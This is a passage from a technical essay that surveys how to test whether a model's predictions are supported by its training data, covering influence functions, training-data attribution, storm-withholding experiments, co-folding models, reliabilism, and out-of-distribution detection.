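*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of deleting examples and training further. For a tiny network that classified irises, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network of this kind from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

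Larger networks generally did worse. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the ordinary correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights, 0.83 for one with 44,000 and 0.24 for ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. The decline was milder on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-50 reached 0.46. Basu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to curvature, which increased with depth and made the approximation in step 2 less accurate.

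On ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the formula. Training the network a little longer without removing any images changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. Retraining was therefore too noisy to be a reliable standard, and the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million may be too small to measure.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the estimates are accurate for a different quantity than the effect of deleting an example and retraining. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different solution even if the deleted example hardly matters, and training for longer changes the network whether or not an example is deleted. They argue that influence functions approximate the effect of a more modest change, which is to adjust the trained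 network to fit one example slightly worse while penalizing changes to its predictions on the training data and to its weights. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function.

They deleted 20 random examples from the digit data, one at a time, and correlated the influence estimates with the change in test loss under each procedure:

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | Adjusted with penalties |
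|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each figure is rough because it rests on twenty deletions, but the contrast is clear. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that the estimates predict the effect of fine-tuning for a limited time, not the effect of retraining in general.

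Bae and colleagues are right that the modest question is good enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for judging support, because the penalties keep the network close to what it learned from the full data, including anything it learned from the example being tested.

Even exact retraining can mislead if it removes only one example at a time. Suppose we repeat each of the five measurements 100 times and get the same values. The leverage at *x* = 10 falls from 10.2 to 0.102, so the prediction there has much better support. But deleting one of the 100 measurements at *x* = 2 now lowers the prediction by only about 0.04, instead of 11. A low influence score can therefore mean that no training example is relevant to the prediction, or that thousands are and no single one is essential.

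Deleting groups of examples and retraining the model would separate these cases. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes methods that retrain models on random subsets of the data, and a common test of whether influence scores predict those models' outputs. This works where training takes little compute, but training a large language model hundreds of times to explain one sentence would be too expensive.

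### Influence in language models

Influence methods for language models therefore rely on heavy approximation, and until recently nobody had checked them against a known answer in pretraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full training text and another on a copy from which they had removed every sentence they could find with a certain property. If only the first model handled that property correctly, it had presumably learned to do so from the removed sentences, and a good influence method should rank those sentences near the top.

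Their models were small ones of the GPT-2 type, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. They scored each method by the share of its ten top-ranked sentences that had the property:

| Property | Best share among the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
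| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Keyword search found sentences with words like "himself" every time, but it did no better than the best influence method on anything else. The influence rankings also used the difference in influence between a correct sentence and an incorrect one, so the researchers had to know the right answer in advance. For two of the grammatical patterns, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough.

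Many of the apparent misses were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a rescaling step that favours very short texts.

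Deleting the sentences about facts had a surprisingly small effect. The model trained on all of Wikipedia got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, or about 660. The second model was trained on no sentence in which the filter found both names together, and for less common names, on no sentence with either. It still got about 400 of those 660 facts right. Some sentences may have slipped through the filter, and a model can sometimes guess a birthplace or a capital from common patterns. The support for a fact may also be spread over many sentences that never state it, in which case no short list of sources would be accurate.

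Earlier results on larger models are consistent with this. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes several findings that influence estimates can correspond weakly to what happens when developers reweight or filter the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever attribution method gives the answer they want. On current evidence, influence scores are reasonable for finding candidate sources for an answer, but they don't establish that the answer depends on those sources.

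### Finding the same words in the training text

Searching the training text directly takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds passages in a language model's response that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the largest OLMo model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per response.

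The average response in the OLMoTrace test has 458 tokens and contains about 105,000 possible passages. Checking each against the whole training text would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in that text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the response, it looks up where the rest of the response would fall in this order and compares it with the entries on either side. This takes only one lookup per starting word. OLMoTrace then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about 23 for an average response, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their words match the conversation.

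In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents and could show where the documents came from, so a reader could judge whether to trust them when checking the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it.

A match doesn't show that the matching pages caused the model's sentence. If someone deleted those pages and retrained the model, it would probably write much the same sentence, because many other pages give the same date in different words. A match may not be evidence for the claim either. If a model writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the search may well find pages that quote the claim to refute it.

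The absence of a match is also inconclusive, because a model can learn a fact from a paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it was 30 to 45 percentage points worse than another method at ranking the true source. Each new name broke up a match, leaving short pieces that many unrelated programs share.

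### Training without the strongest storms

A more convincing check is to withhold a whole kind of example from training and see which abilities the network loses. Weather models suit this well because their developers have decades of records and some of the models need little enough computing power to be trained repeatedly.

Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record has no example, as *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explains. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues made artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on all the data and another without any tropical cyclones of Category 3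 or above (sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour). For the rest, they removed such storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms (at least 252 kilometres an hour).

All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But the one trained without strong storms from any basin could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. The versions trained without strong storms from one basin could still forecast them there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

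This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring support directly in a deep network. The forecasts of Category 5 storms depended on strong storms in the training data. Part of that support came from storms in another ocean, so a map of where strong storms occurred in the training data would have put the boundary of support in the wrong place. The usual score for global accuracy hardly differed between the versions, so it would not have revealed the problem.

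The experiment is limited as a general method. Someone had to suspect in advance that storm strength mattered, and the result applies to a class of forecasts rather than to any particular one. The experiment also tested only one network design, and removing strong storms from the training data does not show how well a model forecasts them when the data include plenty.

Models that have learned from such storms can forecast them very well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model trained partly on a global database of past cyclones. On cyclones from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other AI models on 178 cyclones and found that the two in operational use beat a leading conventional forecast by a wider margin near cyclones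 than over the whole globe. The storms in the first test were new to the model, but its training data included similar ones.

### Changing what should determine the answer

Researchers can also change the input without changing the model. If they remove the information that should determine the prediction and the prediction stays the same, the model must have been relying on something else.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their first case was the human protein CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged parts of the protein help hold it in the binding pocket. All four models put ATP in roughly the right position in the natural protein, with errors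 from 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms.

Masters and colleagues then replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. In one version they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the contacts. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. In a third they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in each pocket.

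| Amino acids in the pocket | Chance that ATP is bound, in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 61% | ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 42% | ATP in the same general position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two models leave ATP fully in the pocket; two shift it but keep it nearby |
| Very different | 0% | ATP still in the pocket |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the simulation also left ATP bound much of the time. The other two results are strong evidence. Some of the predicted structures even had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

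CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, so the models might have memorized it. But a second protein, MEK1, was not, and three of the four models placed its ligand correctly and kept it there through all three sets of changes. Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. Among the predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions in the natural proteins. After the changes, it still placed between 42% and 52% of them there, so a high confidence score did little to rule out the error.

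Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative groups with positive ones, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket, while the other two models hardly changed their predictions. When they added small methyl groups to a sugar so that it no longer fitted its protein, Chai-1 moved it out after the first addition. In the simulation, the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time after the first addition and only 6% after the second. Some models therefore respond to physical changes in the ligand, but not reliably or at the right time.

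The hidden layers may be only part of the problem. Along with the protein's sequence, most co-folding models receive sequences and structures of related proteins found in databases. Masters and colleagues point out that replacing a few amino acids probably leaves the search results unchanged, so much of the input stays the same. The models then predict what is true of the protein's relatives. That is usually a good guess for a natural protein, with plenty of support in the data, but a bad one for a protein that someone has altered on purpose. Drug designers and protein engineers are interested in such changes.

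### Opacity and reliability

Outside checks matter to philosophers too, who have asked what could justify believing the output of a process that nobody can follow. In an influential 2009 definition, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge. He called it essentially opaque if someone with that person's abilities could never know all of this. Anyone with a network's weights can print them, but no human can survey what billions of them do together, so large networks seem opaque in both senses.

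We could understand every step of a network's computation and still not know whether its prediction has support. Anyone can see how the line *y* = *x* gives 10 at *x* = 10, but that prediction may have excellent support or hardly any, depending on which of the two sets of measurements it rests on.

Emily Sullivan makes a related argument about scientific understanding in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). She argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty, and not by the model's complexity. A network that detects skin cancer from photographs can be opaque and still useful for understanding, because doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. A network that supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces lacks such evidence. Even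 if it is often right, it may be responding to grooming or to how people photograph themselves.

Link uncertainty helps explain why Masters and colleagues' results are troubling. Chemists have excellent evidence that contacts in the pocket hold a ligand in place, but the experiments suggest that the models' predictions often don't depend on those contacts. The concept is less useful for judging individual answers, because good evidence that moles and cancer are related doesn't show whether the training photographs included skin like a particular patient's.

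Juan Durán and Nico Formanek accept that some opacity will remain. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), they argue that people may trust the result of a computer simulation if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. They call this computational reliabilism. The evidence for reliability includes tests of the software, comparisons with measurements, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán extends the idea to machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023) and stresses that this evidence is external to the algorithm, so no one needs to show its inner workings.

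Durán (2025) applies it to baricitinib, an arthritis drug that researchers identified as a possible treatment for COVID-19 with the help of an AI system from BenevolentAI. He asks what justified the researchers in believing the result, and looks for an answer that doesn't depend on making the algorithm transparent. In a later chapter, Durán (2026) counts research cultures and experts' competence among the indicators, alongside formal methods and measurements of the algorithm.

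Some philosophers think reliability is not enough when a wrong answer can harm people. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that using a model in such cases may require moral justification, which has to come from robust human procedures around its output. A hospital with a reliable diagnostic network could still owe patients a way to challenge its answers.

### When a track record applies

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) notes that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field and that even computer scientists don't fully understand why some models succeed on new data. But he thinks it seems fair to say that we are justified in believing AlphaFold 2's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation, because of its record. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and comparisons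 with measurements suggest that a high fraction are very accurate.

A model's record on natural proteins is good evidence about other natural proteins of the same kinds, but poor evidence about altered ones. AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly on a standard benchmark, but when proteins were altered so that their pockets had no room for ligands, it still put ligands in them.

Philosophers know a version of this difficulty as the generality problem for reliabilism. Every prediction belongs to many classes. The same output can be classed as a prediction by AlphaFold 3, as one of its predictions for human proteins, or as one of its predictions for human proteins with altered pockets, and each class has a different reliability. Even if we use the narrowest class for which good test results exist, someone has to decide whether a new input belongs to it, which is the problem of drawing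 the boundary of a familiar domain. Reliabilism doesn't tell us where to draw that boundary, though it gives a sensible account of how much weight a track record deserves once the boundary is in place.

In weather forecasting, the problem is worst for unprecedented events. Learned models now match or beat conventional ones on many overall measures, but *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that they do worse on such extremes. These events are so rare that they barely affect average scores, and a forecaster may have to wait decades for a track record on them. Physics-based models have no track record on unprecedented events either, but they use equations for air motion and heat transfer that scientists have also tested in laboratories (although developers tune other parts of these models to past weather). Those tests can give some support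 to a forecast of a storm stronger than any on record.

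## Is the evidence lost or only unread? Tests on image classifiers

If hidden layers discard the evidence that an image is unfamiliar, even a probe trained on labelled unfamiliar images should fail to find it. If the evidence survives and the output ignores it, the probe should succeed. Probing earlier layers can also show where a loss happens, since by the data-processing inequality they hold at least as much evidence as the last one:

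| What happens to the evidence | Probe on an early layer | Probe on the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| The first layers discard it | Fails | Fails |
| Later layers discard it | Succeeds | Fails |
| It survives, but the output ignores it | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A success tells us more than a failure, because a probe that fails may be too simple or may have seen too few examples.

### A probe that has seen the unfamiliar images

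Li and colleagues probed the last hidden layer of two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ViTs split an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The team took unfamiliar images from three collections: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures, and iNaturalist (plants and animals). For each network and collection, they trained a linear classifier, the "Oracle", to separate representations of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, and tested it on images not used to train it.

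On the harder collections, even the Oracle could not cleanly separate the two kinds of image. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, 1 minus the Oracle's AUROC, irreducible error from indistinguishable features. An ordinary detector does worse, and they attribute much of the difference to irrelevant features, which vary a lot but don't help tell the two kinds apart.

To measure this second error, they helped a detector based on Mahalanobis distance by restricting it to the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar representations together varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the detector's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average.

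An artificial example shows why this choice can matter so much. Suppose a hidden representation is a list of 100 independent numbers, each with variance 1. Every number has a mean of 0 for familiar images, and unfamiliar images differ only in that the first number has a mean of 3.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Squared distance from zero, all 100 numbers | 0.67 |
| Squared distance from zero, first number only | 0.97 |
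| Linear classifier trained on both kinds of image | 0.98 |

The detector that uses all 100 numbers falls 0.33 short of perfect, even though they contain almost all the evidence. Noise from irrelevant features, which make up 99 of the numbers, accounts for 0.30 of the shortfall. Indistinguishable features account for 0.02, and the remaining 0.01 comes from using squared distance, which is a slightly worse rule than the trained one.

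Now suppose the unfamiliar images differ in the second number instead. The detector that uses only the first number drops to 0.5, while the one that uses all 100 stays at 0.67. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a real network, the smaller ViT. Keeping the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened it for Textures and iNaturalist. Developers would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar images look like to choose the right features.

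For both ViTs, choosing the features closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the Oracle, so their detectors failed mainly because they used the evidence badly. Larger networks also lost less of the evidence, though the improvement was slow. The largest that Li and colleagues tested, ViT-G/14, learned its features from a huge collection of unlabelled images by a method called DINOv2. Its irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was still over 5%. If the Oracle is the best possible probe, this error reflects a real loss of evidence, but it also means that most of the evidence was available.

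The Oracle may not be the best possible probe, because it is linear. If a single feature were +1 for one familiar class, −1 for another and 0 for every unfamiliar image, no linear rule would do better than guessing, since half the familiar images would lie on each side of the unfamiliar ones. Yet distance from zero would separate them perfectly. Unfamiliar images often activate features more weakly, so the concern is plausible. However, none of the six ordinary detectors that Li and colleagues compared with the Oracle ever beat it, though some use nonlinear rules. "Irreducible" is too strong, but the Oracle is probably a decent guide to what a simple probe can find.

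Li and colleagues' most striking example of overlap is less conclusive than it looks. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Feature collapse would look like this, but the plot shows only two directions of a representation with hundreds, and the 0.537 comes from a detector fitted without any images of dogs. They don't report an Oracle score for this network.

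They also compared 54 networks and found that more accurate ones were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. Some had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, before specializing in the 1,000 classes. Their detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved sharply, while their accuracy hardly changed. Those images come from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from images like them. Training on a kind of image can thus help a network flag it as outside its classes, so the flag isn't reliable evidence that the training data lacked such images.

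### Evidence that the output leaves out

Li and colleagues also tested scores computed from the output of 14 networks, including ViT-G/14. They set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured how many unfamiliar images also passed. When the score was the network's confidence, an average of 66.5% passed. Three other scores, including the highest class score before softmax, each let through more than 60%. Random guessing would let through 95%, so the scores carry some information, but the detectors miss too many unfamiliar images to be much of a safeguard.

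The low scores have two causes. First, many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably have low confidence in any one label. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. Second, networks label some unfamiliar images with high confidence. Pictures of striped textures received about the same confidence as familiar photographs, and a small network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labeled real trucks.

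The problem also appears in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on familiar test data. But at the same threshold, scores based on its outputs misclassified at least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions as familiar, which is no better than guessing.

If the output and the hidden representation failed on different images, adding their scores should help. Adding them helped for some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

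In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the attenuation hypothesis to explain what the output leaves out. Classes need different features, so each class gives many features a weight close to zero, and its score barely depends on them.

Suppose a class has weights of 1, 1 and 0, and a typical member has the features (2, 2, 0). An unfamiliar image with the features (2, 1.9, 5) scores 3.9, almost the same as the typical member's 4. The third feature would distinguish the unfamiliar image, but its zero weight keeps it out of the score. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is 1 when they match. Between this image's features and the typical ones, it is only 0.48.

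COSTARR puts the features and their weighted versions into one long list, computes the list's cosine similarity to the average list for the predicted class, rescales the result, and multiplies it by the normalized top score. In one example, 40 familiar images of an ImageNet class had an average class score of 8.96, and the unfamiliar images that the network most confidently put in that class averaged 8.14. The two groups' average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. This class was chosen as an illustration, but Rabinowitz and colleagues also report significant improvements on five large networks and found that both parts of the list were necessary.

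Attenuation fits the familiarity hypothesis, since small weights would keep unexpected features from affecting a class score much. It also explains how evidence can pass through every hidden layer and still disappear in the last step.

### Reading earlier layers

In *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues looked for evidence in the earlier layers of seven kinds of image network. One was CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". The researchers computed a confidence score at each layer by feeding that layer's representation into the part of the network that normally processes the last layer's output.

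No single layer reliably outperformed the last layer. Averaging the scores of several layers, usually three to six, worked better, but the benefit depended on the network. CLIP improved most. Its layers differed from one another more than those of ordinary classifiers, yet they often predicted the same class. Combining layers changed little in ViTs trained as classifiers.

Single layers may still contain the evidence despite their weak results. The final part of a network learned to use only the last layer's features, and an early layer may represent the same information differently. Training a separate probe on each layer would be a fairer test.

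To choose layers without using any unfamiliar images, Meza De la Jara and colleagues made a histogram of the scores that each combination of layers gave familiar images, then picked the combination with the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated scores. For one version of CLIP, this cut the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 42% to 31% on average. The share fell from 57% to 26% for textures but rose from 37% to 46% for SUN, a collection of scenes. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a detector can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, since one that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but couldn't tell them apart.

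Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, read earlier layers without relying on the network's final part. At each of the last three stages of a network, they average the activations over the picture, scale the result to length 1, and compute a mean for each class from familiar examples. A new image's score is its highest cosine similarity to any class mean, averaged over the stages. Using three stages worked better than using the last alone on all three datasets.

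Their headline improvement of 4.41 points in AUROC is less impressive in context. It compares their method with a detector called NNGuide on one ImageNet network, where two other detectors scored higher than either. Their results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 say more about where the evidence lies:

| Network | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
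| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-100 | House numbers | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The method of Gul and colleagues is good at detecting images of house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs of other things, it does slightly worse than confidence on one network and clearly worse on the other. The earlier stages seem to retain evidence about the general look of a picture, which doesn't help a classifier trained on one style of picture.

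Medical images show a similar pattern. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) tested each layer of a medical version of CLIP. Early layers worked best for microscope slides of tissue, and middle layers worked best for brain MRI scans.

The last layer's confidence had an AUROC of 0.086 when brain MRI was the familiar data and scans from very different collections were the unfamiliar data. This is far worse than guessing, which gives 0.5, because the network was systematically more confident about the unfamiliar scans. Reversing the score would have given 0.914, so the last layer did separate the two groups, but the usual rule ranked them in the wrong order. A combination of layers reached 0.992. For tissue slides from other cancers, species and scanners, however, combining layers raised the AUROC only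 from 0.505 to 0.546, and on a second medical network the AUROC fell from 0.527 to 0.364.

Rai and colleagues also found that, on small datasets, changing the number of bars in the histogram could lower the entropy rule's AUROC by up to 19.3 points, so they average the entropy over several histograms. Even then, it is hard to know which layer to read without examples of what the rule should detect.

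### Uncertainty about the weights

Developers can also look for signs of unfamiliarity in the disagreement between several networks that fit the training data equally well. If one network gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and another gives it 10%, the average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, measures their disagreement and is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

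entropy of average prediction = average entropy of predictions + disagreement

Li and colleagues argue that this measures the wrong thing. With unlimited familiar data, only one setting of the weights would remain plausible, so the disagreement would vanish even for unfamiliar inputs. They tested this by training a Bayesian last layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights, to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the range narrowed and the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer.

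The argument is right about the size of epistemic uncertainty, but that uncertainty could still rank inputs. In the straight-line example, repeating the five measurements 100 times divides the leverage by 100 everywhere. Leverage at *x* = 10 is still 51 times as high as at *x* = 0, and AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on the order of the scores. The problem arises when the score also includes noise. The total variance, σ²(1 + *h*(*x*)), was 9.3 times as high at *x* = 10 as at *x* = 0 before the repetition but is only 1.1 times as high after it. Li and colleagues scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged prediction, which also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

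More data also does not have to reduce epistemic uncertainty everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted two models to data with a gap in the middle, first with 1,000 points and then with a million. With a million points, a model with a fixed number of features became almost certain inside the gap, while their Gaussian process stayed about as uncertain there as before.

### Networks built to preserve distances

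Some researchers have tried to stop the layers from losing the evidence at all. They ask for a network whose hidden representation *h* satisfies, for any two inputs *x* and *y*,

*a*‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*y*)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x* − *y*‖

with *a* greater than zero. The left side rules out feature collapse, because different inputs must have different representations. The right side stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the representation. The small network in the earlier example fails this test, since it gives (2, 0.3) and (2, 500) the same representation and *a* would have to be zero.

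Residual connections help to meet the condition. They add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes *h*(*x*) = *x* + *g*(*x*) and *g* only has to learn a correction. Suppose that *g* never stretches a distance by more than a factor *c*. The distance between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) can then differ from the distance between *x* and *y* by at most *c*‖*x* − *y*‖, so

(1 − *c*)‖*x* − *y*‖ ≤ ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*y*)‖ ≤ (1 + *c*)‖*x* − *y*‖

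If *c* is below 1, the layer cannot map two different inputs to the same output. Spectral normalization controls *c* by finding the most a layer's weights can stretch any input and scaling the weights down if that amount exceeds a limit.

In practice, the guarantee is weak or absent. With *c* = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its size or stretch it 58-fold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues allow each layer of their DUE network a factor of 3, because tighter limits hurt accuracy. The left side of the inequality then guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that the steps that reduce an image's resolution also fail the condition.

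DUE also cannot satisfy the condition for every possible image, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and DUE's last hidden representation has only 640. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 must give some pairs of different inputs the same output. At best, such a network can keep apart the images people are likely to give it.

Even so, these networks detect unfamiliar images better than ordinary networks do. At separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.932 for an ordinary network of the same design and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. It is harder to say how much the distance condition contributed. An unconstrained deep kernel model did no better than guessing and a constrained one reached 0.959, but van Amersfoort and colleagues used a VGG network, which has no residual connections, for the first and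 a wide ResNet for the second.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, dropped the Gaussian process. Their method, DDU, trains a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits one normal distribution per class to its hidden representations. A low density under these distributions marks an input as unfamiliar, while the ordinary output shows whether a familiar input is ambiguous. The table compares DDU with the entropy of an ordinary network's output and that of an ensemble's averaged output:

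| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, DDU | AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 |

DDU matches an ensemble of five networks on the small images with a fraction of the computation. On ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, DDU beats an ensemble of three networks but still performs close to chance.

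Some other tests come closer to measuring support. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on growing shares of a set of clear and ambiguous handwritten digits. As they added data, the density rose while the output's entropy stayed about the same, which is how a measure of support and a measure of ambiguity should behave. They then used the density to choose which digits to label next, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. With 240 labelled digits, the network reached 70% accuracy. When they chose by the output's entropy instead, accuracy never got much above 50%, because ambiguous digits tend to have the highest entropy, and the network learns little from them.

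Later results have been less favorable. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), by Postels and colleagues, found that methods of this family detect unfamiliar inputs well but are poorly calibrated when conditions change gradually, meaning that their uncertainty didn't reliably match how often they were wrong. For example, a method can correctly rank house numbers as less familiar than photographs but poorly predict whether the network will classify slightly foggier photographs correctly.

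*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) instead encouraged the layers to collapse, using CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each representation towards the mean of its class. Adding CenterLoss to a CIFAR-10 network improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC for unfamiliar images from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small but in the direction the first view predicts. Ray's system had an unfair advantage over the detectors it beat, because part of it was trained on 5,000 house-number pictures and house numbers were one of the test sets. The versions with and without CenterLoss shared this advantage, so it affects the comparison between them much less.

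Developers can also encourage the network to keep the evidence by training it on unfamiliar images. In outlier exposure, the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these images. Li and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network, using photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar images. Detection improved for most new kinds of object, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from those photographs. The network also became less accurate on familiar objects under new conditions, by over 10% across the datasets tested. It had learned to make uncertain predictions for pictures that it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

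### Information that exists and information a probe can use

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) seems to rule out any loss in language models. It offers a proof that different prompts produce different hidden representations, and reports that billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same representation. It also presents an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the representations. The topological obstacle for images doesn't apply, because prompts are sequences of separate tokens and don't fill a continuous space.

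If the result is right, the representations of these models contain all the information in the prompt, including any evidence that it is unfamiliar. They may still contain it in a form that no ordinary detector would notice. Suppose a layer receives *x*₁, recorded to two decimal places, and *x*₂, a whole number from 0 to 500, and outputs

*h* = *x*₁ + *x*₂/1,000,000

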